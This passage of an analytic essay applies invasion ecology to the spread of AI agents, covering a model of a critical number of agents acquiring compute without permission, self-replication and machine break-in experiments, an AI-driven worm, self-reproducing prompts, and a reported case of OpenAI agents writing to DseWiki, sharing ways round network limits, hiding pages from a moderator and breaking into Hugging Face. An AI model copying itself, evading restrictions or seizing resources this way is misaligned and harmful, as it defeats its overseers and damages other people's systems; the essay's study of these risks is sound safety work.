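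The effect was weaker in plants than in animals, perhaps because many plants can reproduce without a partner. AI agents can too, so the number released may matter less for them. The meta-analysis also left out studies of spread. A large release may help a population get started without much affecting how far it later spreads.

### Do people release more of what already works?

Much of the historical evidence comes from New Zealand, where nineteenth-century settlers formed acclimatisation societies to import and release birds. Veltman, Nee and Crawley (1996), in *Correlates of Introduction Success in Exotic New Zealand Birds*, analysed 496 introductions of 79 species. Species were more likely to establish themselves if the societies released more birds and released them more often.

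However, species with more releases also had a higher chance of success per release. This shouldn't happen under the simple formula, in which every release has the same chance. Later birds may have reinforced a struggling population, or the societies may have noticed which species were doing well and ordered more of them. Moulton et al. (2014) ask whether releasing many birds made a species succeed or early success led people to release more.

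Moulton and Cropper (2019), in *Propagule pressure does not consistently predict the outcomes of exotic bird introductions*, made this objection using data on 832 introductions from around the world. Groups of 2 to 10 birds succeeded 28% of the time and groups of 11 to 100 succeeded 34% of the time, which is not a significant difference. They also noted that managers often add game birds to established populations to give hunters more to shoot. One entry in the database is for 4,114,235 common pheasants, which cannot sensibly all be counted as founders.

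*The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations* analyses the same 832 records and reaches the opposite conclusion, that success clearly rises with the number released. Moulton and Cropper had sorted the releases into 38 size classes, which held from 4 to 227 records each, and the effect appears once the analysis accounts for these differences. The paper also responds to the objection that early success led people to release more birds. Earlier work had found the same effect among birds that people released only once.

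The effect therefore seems real but much smaller in these records than in the experiments. A tenfold increase in the number released multiplied the odds of success by about 1.4, or by about 2.6 after allowing for the kind of bird and the location. The number released explained roughly an eighth of the variation in outcomes, and adding the kind of bird and the location raised this to nearly half. Many of the releases also involved far more than 100 birds, a range in which numbers make less difference. In two of Moulton and Cropper's size classes, centred on about 1,750 and 2,160 birds, only one introduction in 20 succeeded, so even a few thousand birds can still die out in an unsuitable place.

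The kind of animal also matters. *Propagule size and the relative success of exotic ungulate and bird introductions* (2001) finds that hoofed mammals in New Zealand were much more likely to establish than birds for the same number released.

The re-analysis of single releases doesn't rule out one form of the objection, that people may release more of a species from the start because they expect it to thrive. Experiments do rule this out, because the researchers decide how many individuals each group gets. Accidental introductions, such as mussel larvae carried in ballast tanks, also help because nobody chooses the species for its prospects. In the historical records, though, the effects of traits and of the number released may be mistaken for each other. Cassey, Blackburn and colleagues (2004), in *Global patterns of introduction effort and establishment success in birds*, warned that studies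 which ignore the number released will be flawed if that number is related to the traits they examine.

### Strength in numbers

In the simple formula, a hundred individuals have the same chance whether people release them together or one at a time. This is no longer true if they help each other survive. In 1932 the ecologists Warder Allee and Edith Bowen found that goldfish in water poisoned with silver lived longer in a group than alone.

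Ecologists use the term Allee effect when a population's growth rate per individual rises with the size of the population. A weak Allee effect only slows the growth of small populations, but a strong one makes populations below a certain size shrink, even in a place where a larger population would grow. For example, a few beetles scattered over a county may rarely find mates, while a few thousand would find them easily.

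AI agents don't need mates, but they can share passwords, divide up a difficult task and build on each other's discoveries. In October 2026, Crawley and Tanaka proposed that this cooperation could produce a strong Allee effect in a population of agents that acquire computing power without permission.

### A critical number of agents

Their model starts with agents that work alone. In each round, every agent tries to add to the population, for instance by breaking into a server and starting another agent there. The attempt succeeds with probability q, and each success adds κ agents on average. Over the same round, a fraction μ of the existing agents is lost. If N is the number of agents and τ is the length of a round, the population changes at the rate:

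τ × dN/dt = N × (κq − μ)

The population grows if q is greater than the break-even rate, μ/κ. Suppose each success adds one agent (κ = 1) and a fifth of the agents disappear each round (μ = 0.20), so the break-even rate is 0.20. If q is 0.10, a thousand agents add 100 and lose 200 in a round, while ten agents add 1 and lose 2. Both populations shrink by 10%. Whether a population grows therefore depends on the agents' ability and the conditions around them, not on how many there are.

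Crawley and Tanaka then let the agents work together on one shared attempt per round. If it succeeds, it adds κ new agents for each existing one. The equation stays the same except that q becomes p(N), a probability that depends on how many agents take part:

τ × dN/dt = N × (κp(N) − μ)

To find p(N), they treat the attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each step deeper into the tree multiplies the number of paths to explore, so it takes several times as much work as the step before. They assume that each extra step solves the same fraction of the cases that are still failing, and that the useful work is proportional to the number of agents. Every doubling of the population then removes the same share of the remaining chance of failure. If 16 agents succeed with probability 0.10, the formula is:

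p(N) = 1 − 0.90 × (N/16)^−β

Here β is the collaboration gain, which measures how much extra agents help. In their worked example it is 0.035, a very modest figure. Going from 16 agents to 32 reduces the chance of failure only from 90% to about 88%. But the reductions add up. Setting p(N) equal to the break-even rate of 0.20 gives the critical size:

N = 16 × (0.90/0.80)^(1/0.035) ≈ 463

If each success again adds one agent for each existing one and a fifth of the agents disappear each round, a population of 16 shrinks by 10% a round, while a population of 10,000 of the same agents grows by about 8%. The threshold between decline and growth is about 463 agents.

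The figure of 463 is an illustration, and it is very sensitive to the collaboration gain. Crawley and Tanaka estimated this gain from OpenAI's results for its GPT-5.6 Sol model on a test of writing working attacks on known software flaws. The estimates ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the model did. In the same formula, the lowest estimate gives a threshold of about 1,780 agents and the highest gives about 88. Each estimate rests on three group sizes (1, 4 and 16), and the test did not involve adding agents to a population. Crawley and Tanaka say their model can't be used to determine whether any current population is near a threshold.

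### Testing the assumptions

In the model, each agent faces the same risk of loss whatever the size of the population. In practice, a large population might be easier to notice, and a defender who finds one agent may then search for others like it. But a very large population might overwhelm the people trying to remove it. The threshold is also sensitive to small changes in the loss rate. If a quarter of the agents disappeared each round instead of a fifth, the break-even rate would be 0.25 and the threshold would rise from 463 to about 2,900.

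The model's assumption about resources is more doubtful, because it has a successful attempt by 500 agents add ten times as many new ones as a successful attempt by 50. That is reasonable if the agents steal a key to a large cloud provider, which all of them can then use, but not if they break into one server with room for 20 agents. A population of 500 that loses 100 agents a round could not survive on such servers, even if every attempt succeeded. Larger populations would find it harder to replace their losses, which is the reverse of an Allee effect. Whether there is a threshold therefore depends on the kind of access the agents gain. Even with a cloud provider's key, growth would slow once the spare computing power ran out.

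In an appendix, Crawley and Tanaka examine the assumption about pooled work. If agents duplicate some of each other's efforts, so that twice as many agents do only about 1.65 times as much useful work, the threshold rises to about 1,714. If a bottleneck, such as a shared message channel, makes useful work level off, the threshold in their example is about 550, but with a somewhat lower collaboration gain no population would grow. If crowding eventually reduces the total useful work, only populations between about 761 and 2,610 grow, though they note that agents could avoid this by splitting into separate groups or leaving some members idle. Imperfect cooperation therefore usually changes the threshold, but a threshold still exists.

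The equation describes the average population, but all the agents share one attempt per round, so they succeed or fail together. For example, a population at the threshold might double after each success and lose a fifth of its starting number in each round. With typical luck, it succeeds once in five rounds and ends up about 26% smaller. The average stays level only because a few lucky populations become very large. Most populations would therefore need to start well above 463 to have a good chance of lasting, although a smaller one might also grow if it is lucky.

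### What scale can do without any change in the agent

Running an AI agent more times creates more chances for an unlikely outcome, even if the agent's traits stay the same. Suppose that one run in a million ends with the agent gaining a lasting foothold outside its developer's control. If runs are independent, a developer with a thousand runs has a 0.1% chance of this happening at least once, and a developer with a million runs has a 63% chance.

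Running more agents at once can also bring their number above a threshold. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, while its published results for teams of agents on security tasks, which are a different kind of work, stop at 16. The 10,000 agents doing mathematics are not a population in the model's sense, because only agents that take part in adding more agents would count. If 1% of them did so, the population would be 100, well below the threshold in the worked example, while 5% would make it 500, just above the threshold.

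The two effects call for different precautions. Keeping agents from communicating would stop them from pooling their work, but a million isolated agents would still have a million chances to spread. Reducing the number of runs, or the chance that any one of them gets loose, would reduce both effects.

Investigators should also consider how many agents are in use when they read incident reports. If one company's agents account for 90% of known escapes and 90% of all agents in use, their share of escapes doesn't suggest that they are more likely to escape than others. There is evidence that a trait matters only if agents with it escape or persist more often per run than agents without it, in similar conditions. Runs are easier to count than the birds a New Zealand society released in 1870, but investigators need companies to record and share the figures.

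Crawley and Tanaka recommend that developers gradually raise the number of agents in controlled environments, measure how the success rate changes, and keep deployments below the estimated threshold. This would also guard against a problem that Colautti and colleagues describe with imported species. When officials classify a species as harmless, people may import more of it, and the larger numbers can help it invade. A reassuring test of 16 agents could similarly encourage a developer to deploy thousands.

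## How AI agents have spread so far

None of the well-documented cases shows a population of AI agents growing unaided in an open environment. Agents have copied themselves many times, but on machines researchers had prepared, and usually because someone told them to. On the open internet, people have copied AI models on a huge scale, and agents have left each other thousands of messages, but the agents still depended on someone to start and pay for them. These cases are still the best evidence so far on which traits help agents spread.

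### Copying on request

The simplest test is to give an agent access to a second machine and tell it to copy itself there. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, ran this test on 32 AI systems built on downloadable models. A copy counted as a success if it ran separately from the original and responded to instructions. Each system had ten attempts, and 11 of the 32 succeeded. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to 70% for one with 123 billion.

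OpenAI and Google DeepMind had recently tested stronger models and concluded that they could complete only a few of the key steps of copying themselves. The tasks differed, since the systems in Pan and colleagues' test did not have to find or pay for a machine. The software around the model may also have mattered. Pan and colleagues' software prompted the model to plan three steps ahead, which probably helped it through a long task. An agent's ability to copy itself therefore depends partly on software that anyone can change without changing the model's weights.

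In further trials, some systems copied themselves without explicit instruction after detecting, during an unrelated task, that someone intended to shut them down. But the trials took place in sealed-off environments on a physical server, and none of the copies reached even the transport stage of an invasion.

RepliBench, a set of tests that Black and colleagues published in 2025, covers more of the steps an agent would need to spread by itself: obtaining resources, getting hold of the weights, installing them on new machines and keeping the copy running. On 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026).

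That can still leave an agent unlikely to complete the whole sequence. If the attempts are independent, a 50% chance of at least one success in ten means about a 7% chance per attempt. With only one attempt at each of four such steps, an agent would complete all four about once in 50,000 tries. With ten attempts at each step, it would do so about 6% of the time. The agent's chances therefore depend largely on whether a failed attempt exposes it or uses up something it can't replace. RepliBench scored the steps separately, so it didn't measure this.

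Agents that can copy themselves may differ in how readily they do so. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models as managers of an online service. One task was to keep response time below 50 milliseconds as demand rose. Nobody told the agents to copy themselves, but running more copies was a sensible way to handle the load. The researchers counted how often each agent made more copies than it needed, and found a pronounced tendency to do so in over half of the models.

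Qwen-2.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 both fixed the overload in all ten trials. The Qwen model made too many copies every time, 66 in total, while the Claude model made 20 and never exceeded what the task required. But when the instructions also forbade it to use the cluster's resources, Claude Sonnet 4 still copied itself in all ten trials, whereas OpenAI's o4-mini went from copying itself in nine trials to two.

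Two smaller Qwen models were less likely to make too many copies of themselves when they reasoned before acting, but the difference for each was only two trials out of ten, which could easily be chance. The gap between Qwen-2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 is too large to be chance. It shows that agents with similar skills can differ greatly in how much they copy themselves, and selection can act on that variation. In this experiment, though, all the copies ran on a cluster whose operators could delete them.

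### Breaking into other machines

Air and colleagues made the task harder by requiring the agent to break into the second machine before installing a copy there. The copy had to include the model, its software and its instructions. Each target had a single, easily exploited security flaw and no further defences.

Qwen3.6-27B, a downloadable model with 27 billion parameters, succeeded in 33% of the runs in which it didn't refuse the task. The larger Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19%. Newer models generally did better than older ones. A Qwen model with 35 billion parameters never produced a working copy, but its successor of the same size did so in 13% of runs. Among Anthropic's models, the rate rose from 6% for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% for Opus 4.6, released nine months later. The Claude agents could not copy their own weights because they only had access to their model over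 the internet. They installed Qwen3.5-122B instead, so their successes added to the number of Qwen agents.

Counting refusals as failures lowers these figures considerably. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs, so its rate of leaving a working copy drops from 19% to about 7%. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 drops from 33% to 15%. Leaving refusals out makes sense for measuring skill, but estimates of how fast a population would grow should include them, because an agent that refuses leaves no copies. People can also modify a downloadable model to refuse less, which could raise its growth rate without making it more skilled.

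The copies could make further copies. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of runs in the second round and 6% in the third, against different security flaws. At 9%, an agent would need about eleven attempts on average to replace itself, so the population would shrink unless agents typically kept running long enough to make that many attempts.

In a separate demonstration, Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada and gave it a single instruction. Over the next 2 hours and 41 minutes, working copies appeared on machines in the United States, Finland and India, each installed by the one before. The researchers then stopped the experiment, though the last copy could have continued. This one chain shows how fast copying can go when every step works, but not how often that happens. The copies spread over the internet, but only to machines that the researchers controlled and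 had prepared, and the researchers directed each copy to its next target.

Outside the laboratory, a model's size would be a serious obstacle to spreading. Security experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* say that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably attract attention. One does not think a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos can feasibly copy itself at present, because it needs too many resources.

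In a larger experiment, University of Toronto researchers built a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, around a downloadable model (Fortune, 2026). They ran it 15 times on a simulated company network of 33 machines. Ordinary worms usually rely on one security flaw, so fixing it stops them. This one used the model to look for flaws in each new machine, and ran more copies of the model on machines it had taken over. It broke into about 23 machines on average and spread to about 20 within seven days, with up to seven generations of copies (Particle.news, *Researchers Show AI-Powered Worm That Adapts and Runs on Infected Machines*).

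Of all these experiments, the Toronto one comes closest to showing a growing population. The worm went from one machine to 20 in a week, which is a little over four doublings. Copies with identical weights can still find different ways into different machines, which partly answers the point that exact copies share every weakness, although they would all fail if the model itself stopped working. But the network was closed and had only 33 machines for the worm to use. The figures also describe only the machines the worm gained. To establish itself on a real network, it would have to gain machines at least as fast as it lost them once people started removing it.

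Larger models also need expensive chips, which are much scarcer than ordinary computers. Zhou and Freeman therefore examined small models and cheap household devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes, in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026). In their tests at Anthropic, a model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps needed for replication, but made mistakes when they had to combine them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests.

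Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach the level of GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and think that small replicators may be possible soon afterwards. They estimate that a population of these replicators might double only every few days. That is much slower than the chain from Canada to India, which produced a new copy about every 54 minutes, but still fast by ecological standards. If the population doubled every three days and nobody removed any copies, it would grow from one device to about a thousand in a month.

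This forecast is based on separate skills, much like the forecasts for fish that had not yet reached the Great Lakes. It depends on small models continuing to improve and on real devices being about as easy to use as those in the tests. The estimated doubling time describes only additions, so it can't show whether a population of agents on household devices would last.

### Copies that vary

An agent that copies its weights exactly can spread, but its descendants will all have the same weights. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) looked for ways a language model could reproduce with inherited variation.

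In the main experiment, a short computer program passes from parent to offspring like a genome. The parent model writes out the program, and running it trains a new model whose only skill is to write out the same program. That model's output then starts the next generation. Each model chooses characters partly at random, so it sometimes makes errors, which act as mutations.

The first version had a genome of 1,791 bytes and a model with about 1.2 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Hintze followed it for three generations, with 20 offspring in each. Between 14 and 15 of the 20 were exact copies, and every error in the others stopped the program from working. When Hintze added comments, which the computer ignores when running the program, some errors became harmless. One program with a harmless error passed it to all 20 of its offspring, and one of those passed it to all 20 of its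 own. So these models can reproduce and pass on differences to their offspring.

In later experiments, selection improved the models and adapted them to narrow tasks. Selection also tends to reduce copying errors, because most of them are harmful. A language model could in principle copy itself without any errors, and its descendants would then stop evolving because they would no longer vary.

Hintze also tested whether a more useful model could pass on its knowledge by training a new one. Even for Qwen3-0.6B, among the smallest pre-trained language models, this took days of computing and billions of words and word fragments. The new model learned the genome almost perfectly but acquired only part of its parent's knowledge. Hintze concludes that reproducing this way isn't yet practical for large models.

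The models that could do something useful on a new machine copy themselves exactly, while Hintze's evolving models can do little except reproduce. An agent could combine useful abilities with variation by copying its weights exactly and changing only its instructions or memory, which are much easier to edit.

### Text that spreads between agents

Instructions and memory are also far easier to move than weights. *Personality self-replicators* reports that the text files defining an agent built with OpenClaw, a framework for running AI agents over long periods, come to about 50 kilobytes. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Qwen3.6-27B take up about 54 gigabytes, roughly a million times as much. However, the text does nothing until a model reads it, and that model often runs on a company's servers.

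Text can also spread without any agent copying itself. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues demonstrated a malicious prompt that spread from one application to another through the language models inside them. In September 2026, OpenAI reported finding self-reproducing prompts in simulation. Such a prompt multiplies by getting existing agents to pass it on, much as a virus relies on its hosts, so it can become common while the number of agents stays the same.

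The largest known case on the open internet happened on DseWiki, a 25-year-old German-language website for programmers that anyone can edit. The site was nearly abandoned, with about 20 edits in the previous decade. Seetharaman and Satter (Reuters, 4 September 2026) reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits there. About half of the agents used names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Fortune (2026) also identifies the agents as OpenAI's.

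collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* is an account by the researchers who discovered the edits. Their best guess is that OpenAI had given its agents timed research tasks and let them read the internet but not write to it. The agents found a way to write anyway and made their first successful edit to DseWiki on 24 May. At first they posted useful links. In mid-June their activity rose sharply, and they began to address one another, share answers and exchange ways around their restrictions. On 20 June one agent posted a way around the network limits, and 14 minutes later another wrote that it had worked.

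The agents also tried to keep their pages from disappearing. In June the site's moderator started deleting them, and on 19 June an agent noticed that the moderator was working in alphabetical order. It made a backup page with a name beginning "ZZZ", so that the moderator would reach it last. In other messages, agents discussed how to preserve an agent's communications after it had shut down.

Computers linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June. The edits stopped abruptly the next day and resumed only on 1 and 2 July. The researchers think OpenAI probably intervened. If so, a single company could apparently stop the activity within about a day, and the agents had not established themselves, because they lasted only as long as someone supported them, like the budgerigars of Tresco.

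Satter and Seetharaman report in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that independent investigators found similar messages on more than ten other sites. One investigator counted 18, and the group that discovered the wiki counted 23. The sites included a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts schoolteacher had set up in 2008 and the personal websites of two Polish technology workers. DseWiki's operator spent hours cleaning up.

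Many of these sites were obscure and ran old software that the agents could write to. This fits the pattern among plants and birds, whose successful newcomers often do well in places people have altered. But investigators found most of the messages by searching for text or usernames that matched those on DseWiki. They would have missed agents that wrote about other things, so the list of sites is a poor guide to where agents in general can spread.

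Agents on the wiki also learned methods from agents they did not descend from, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from other bacteria. An agent that read how to get around the network limits could use the method at once, and an agent started later could still find it. Most of what the agents shared helped them finish their assigned tasks.

In July, OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. According to the account on collusion.wiki, about 700 agents took part, and they were probably a separate group from those on the wiki. OpenAI told Reuters that it had found no other activity of similar severity or scale. The attack did more serious harm than the wiki messages, but a company had started these agents, and the population did not grow to 700 by itself.

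### Models that people copy

People deliberately make most copies of AI models, which counts as breeding in the debate about domestication. Hugging Face keeps a public record of much of this copying. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) examined 1.86 million models there and used developers' labels to work out which models descended from which.

For example, Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, had 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen came directly from the original. Of these, 13 were compressed versions, which need less memory and can run on cheaper machines, and the other five had received further training, usually to suit them to a particular purpose. Only two of the 18 had descendants of their own, and both were among the five with further training. Most of the direct descendants were therefore versions that cost less to run,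 but developers built further only on those with modified abilities. This is a single family, so it can't show that the pattern is general.

Laufer and colleagues then measured how similar related models were by comparing their descriptions, which list details such as the licence, the languages a model handles and its intended task. Models from the same family were more alike than models chosen at random, as one would expect if traits pass from parent to offspring.

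However, two models with the same parent tended to resemble each other more than either resembled the parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite result, because two sets of changes would separate the siblings, while only one would separate each sibling from the parent. Siblings can be closer to each other if they change in the same direction. For example, two developers might each adapt a multilingual model to English alone, and both new models would then differ from the original in the same way.

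The study found several shared directions of change. Models moved from supporting many languages towards English only, and their documentation became shorter and relied more on templates. Licences moved from restrictive terms towards more permissive ones, or towards ones that require later versions to stay open, sometimes contrary to the original model's licence. Laufer and colleagues suggest that market demand and developers' habits may explain these changes.

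The first term of the Price equation describes selection, and the second describes changes between parents and their offspring. Suppose every developer who adapts a model drops all languages except English. English-only models will then become more common even if they have no more descendants than other models. To show that selection also favours them, researchers would have to find that they have more descendants than comparable models that kept several languages.

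The most downloaded model also isn't necessarily the one with the most descendants. The model with the most direct offspring on Hugging Face was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, but the most downloaded was a small tool for detecting explicit images. A tool that does one job well can be useful to many people without giving them a reason to modify it, while a general model gives developers more to build on. Which was more successful depends on whether we count copies or new kinds, much as an invasive plant may be abundant in one place or widespread across many.

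The study's main limitation is that it measured labels rather than behaviour. Developers can write whatever they like in a description, and a model's licence doesn't indicate how the model treats its users. The results therefore can't show whether a tendency to seek power, or to obey instructions, passes from one model to the next. They do show that many traits can shift quickly and in the same direction, without a central plan, in a population that people breed.

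### Agents that need investors

Spore.fun went further by letting a market decide which agents reproduced. Marvin Tong of the Phala Network, a blockchain project, designed it as a contest among AI agents. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes the rules. Each agent has its own digital token, which people can buy. An agent may have two offspring if the total value of its tokens reaches a threshold, which was 500,000 at the time. Token holders can vote on the offspring's traits, and agents that do badly die out. The contest produced at least three generations.

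Under these rules, more than half of the agents would have to reach the threshold for each generation to be larger than the last. If 60 out of 100 agents reached it, they would have 120 offspring, while if 40 did, they would have 80. Growth depends on how much money people are willing to put in, so if buyers lost interest in the contest, the population would shrink even if the agents were as capable as before.

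*Conversable Complexity* (2026) discusses Botao Amber Hu and Helena Rong's 2025 study of the project and stresses that selection came from outside the system. An agent's success depended on market prices, online attention and contact with people and other agents, with no fixed test of ability. Because the designer did not choose which agents would succeed, the experiment resembles the ecosystem scenario more than the Darwin Gödel Machine does.

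But people bought the tokens and influenced the agents' traits. The project's rules also allowed successful agents to reproduce, so the agents didn't have to find their own way to do it. Spore.fun is therefore evidence that agents can reproduce in a market that people support, but not that they could earn enough to keep running without that support.

It is also hard to say which traits the market favoured. An agent that attracts attention should do better, but a token's price may rise only because buyers expect others to buy it. Two identical agents could then have very different numbers of offspring, depending on which happened to become popular first. That would weaken the link between an agent's traits and its fitness, so selection would change the population slowly or in no consistent direction.

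### Which traits helped on each route

The traits that help an agent spread depend on how the copying happens. The table compares the four routes.

| Route | What spreads | Traits that seem to help | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents copy themselves | Weights, software and instructions | Skill with unfamiliar machines, willingness to copy, low hardware needs | Refusals, failed installations and the supply of suitable machines |
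| Agents pass on text | Prompts, answers and methods | Small size, usefulness to other agents | The text needs agents that someone else runs |
| People copy models | Weights, often modified | Low running cost, usefulness, ease of modification, a permissive licence | People's interest in using or adapting the model |
| Investors fund agents | Agents with traits that token holders influence | Ability to attract attention and money | The amount people are willing to invest |

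Needing little computing power is the trait with the widest support. People can more easily run such a model on their own computers, and an agent based on one could use household devices that can't run a large model. But the model also has to be capable enough to do the job. The smallest model to copy itself in Pan and colleagues' 2025 tests had about 14 billion parameters. By October 2026, a 9-billion-parameter model could handle most of the hardware in Zhou and Freeman's tests, though this was only part of the full task. If small models keep improving, more existing machines will be able to support a self-copying agent.

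An agent's usefulness matters most when someone else decides whether to copy it. Developers adapt models that they or their customers can use, and the agents on DseWiki saved text that helped with their tasks. An agent that takes over a machine without permission does not have to be useful to the machine's owner. Useful agents could still have an advantage in spreading this way, because people install more of them.

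Being easy to modify helps a model spread when people do the copying, because each developer can adapt it to a new purpose. Changes are riskier for an agent that copies itself. Every mutation was fatal in Hintze's first experiment, and an agent that edited its own software could also easily break it. A developer can test a new version and go back to the old one if it fails. An agent could do the same if it had the skill and kept a working copy, but the testing would take time and computing power.

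A higher success rate doesn't always make an agent better at spreading. In Air and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 was the best at breaking into machines and installing copies, but it couldn't transfer its own weights. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded less than half as often, but it could install itself and needed only one chip. Plants face a similar trade-off between heavy and light seeds.

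## Whether seeking power helps an agent spread

So far, low running costs and usefulness have helped AI models and agents spread. According to Premise 5 of the evolutionary argument, power-seeking will help too once people no longer control which agents multiply. Whether it does depends on what an agent gains by taking more than it needs and what happens to the agent afterwards.

### Ability, disposition and success

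Power-seeking is a tendency to pursue more resources, access or influence than the present task needs. It is different from being able to acquire them or already having them. An agent with a company's payment card can rent a hundred servers, even if it never does. It seeks power if it tends to rent servers its task doesn't need, and it has succeeded if it ends up controlling them.

An agent can have the ability to gain resources, the disposition to seek them, or the resources themselves without having the other two. A docile agent with a payment card has only the ability. An agent that keeps applying for accounts and getting turned down has only the disposition. A popular agent whose customers keep raising its budget has many resources without having sought any. Tests of AI agents usually cover one of the three. RepliBench measured ability, because the testers told the agents what to obtain.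 Zhang and colleagues came closer to measuring disposition when they counted how many more copies an agent made than its workload required.

*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) summarizes formal work that defines power as a position. In this work, an agent has more power when it can still attain more value and has kept more options open. Suppose an agent must choose between a corridor that leads to one room and a corridor that leads to a hall with doors to three others. If its goal is equally likely to be in any of the four rooms, the corridor to the hall is the better choice three times out of four. Results like this support instrumental convergence because they concern which choices serve an agent's goals, but they don't show which agents leave more copies.

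Power-seeking also differs from self-preservation. *Human Values Matter* (2026), which examines communities of language-model agents, counts an action as power-seeking if it mainly aims at control, influence or resources beyond what short-term survival requires, and as self-preservation if it mainly aims to avoid imminent starvation or loss. By this standard, an agent that attacks a neighbour is seeking power if it already has plenty of resources, but trying to survive if it is starving.

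Ecologists study three things that resemble power-seeking: competitive dominance (holding back neighbours), aggression, and the capture of resources such as light or nest sites. All three describe what an organism does rather than what it wants. A tall plant shades a short one without wanting anything, and an ecologist can count a bird's attacks without knowing its motives. This makes the comparison with AI easier, because selection can also favour an AI agent's behaviour whether or not a motive lies behind it.

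### Aggression at the frontier

Western bluebirds nest in holes in old trees, and by the late 1930s logging and farming had destroyed most of these nest sites in the valleys of western Montana. When people later put up nest boxes, mountain bluebirds moved in first, but western bluebirds have since been driving them out, as Milius describes in *Science News*. The biologists Renée Duckworth and Alex Badyaev traced the takeover through three decades of records, and from 2001 to 2005 Duckworth tested how aggressive the males were in eight areas.

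Aggressive males arrived first, and Duckworth and Badyaev (2007, abstract on BIO5 Institute's *Renee A Duckworth*) conclude that the link between aggression and dispersal strongly helped the species expand across the northwestern United States. But Schardt (2008) reports in *Macho Birds vs Gentle Dads* that less aggressive males spent more time caring for their young and bred more successfully in the long run. Aggression fell rapidly over five generations.

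A likely explanation is that aggression helped males win nest boxes from another species, but became less useful as fewer of those rivals remained. It continued to harm the males' young. Some of the success attributed to aggression may also have come from dispersal, since the aggressive males were the ones that travelled. A less aggressive male that flew just as far might have done well in an empty valley.

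Selection against aggressive males may not explain the whole decline. Duckworth, Belloni and Anderson (2015) found that western bluebird mothers respond to local resources by changing the birth order of sons and daughters, which affects how aggressive the young become and how far they disperse. A son may therefore differ from his father because their mothers bred in different conditions. This effect belongs to the second term of the Price equation. Something similar could happen with AI agents if those short of money wrote more ruthless instructions for their successors than those with plenty.

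Other animals show parts of the same pattern. Siefferman, Bentz and Rosvall (2023) describe an emerging consensus that particular "pioneering" types drive range expansions. They report that expanding populations are often bolder and more aggressive about territory. These populations also tend to cope better with cold and have stronger immune defences, so aggression is only one of the traits that might help them spread. *Flexible males, proactive females* mentions that sticklebacks colonising fresh water are bolder than those in settled populations, and that they become less bold the longer the population has been established.

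A population may do best with both types. *Dispersal Polymorphism and the Speed of Biological Invasions* models a species in which some individuals disperse well and others breed quickly. The mixture can speed up an invasion if the fast breeders' population grows more than twice as fast as the dispersers'. Otherwise, the invasion moves at the dispersers' speed. A few power-seeking agents could likewise open up new networks for a much larger number of modest ones, and the first arrivals would then be a misleading sample of the population that followed.

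Argentine ants are a more complicated case. People have carried them from South America to many warmer regions, where they overwhelm native ants by force of numbers. In South America, neighbouring colonies usually fight each other. In much of the invaded range, ants from distant nests treat each other as nestmates and form supercolonies. In 1998 the biologists David Holway, Andrew Suarez and Ted Case compared pairs of laboratory colonies that fought each other to pairs that did not. The peaceful pairs lost fewer workers, collected more food and raised more young.

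The ants' dominance over other species therefore depends partly on their lack of aggression towards each other. A single aggression score for each species could hide this. AI agents that compete fiercely with outsiders might likewise spread best if they leave their own copies alone, because agents that take resources from everyone would waste much of their effort competing with each other.

The ants' dominance doesn't always last. In 2012 Meghan Cooling and colleagues reported that Argentine ants had disappeared from 40% of the sites they surveyed in New Zealand, where populations survived for about 14 years on average. Other ants had at least partly recovered afterwards. Dominance evidently didn't prevent these collapses, but nobody knows exactly why they happened, so they don't show that dominance caused them.

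### Borrowed code in Tierra

Tierra, Tom Ray's digital world, is a harder test of the premise that capturing resources is the surest way to multiply. Its programs started with almost nothing except the ability to copy themselves, whereas birds and ants had bodies and habits that evolved long before people moved them. If the premise were right, programs that captured resources should have taken over.

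The first programs had 80 instructions. Ray (1996), in *parasites*, describes one of the earliest adaptations, in which a program shed almost half its code and ran the missing part from a neighbour's copy. It could then reproduce almost twice as fast as its host, because it had only about half as much to copy. The parasite gained this advantage by needing less code of its own, without depriving the host of its code or stockpiling anything.

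Programs could also become more efficient without exploiting other programs. The University of Delaware's Messenger reports that the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor. The largest had over 23,000, but the larger programs soon died out. This result depends partly on how Ray divided processor time, which in some runs favoured small programs. Giving larger programs more time could have changed the outcome.

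Tierra also produced a clear case of resource capture. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) explains that "hyper-parasites" took over the processors of parasites. When a parasite tried to run a hyper-parasite's code, it copied the hyper-parasite instead of itself. Capturing processor time helped hyper-parasites spread because that time went directly into making more copies of them.

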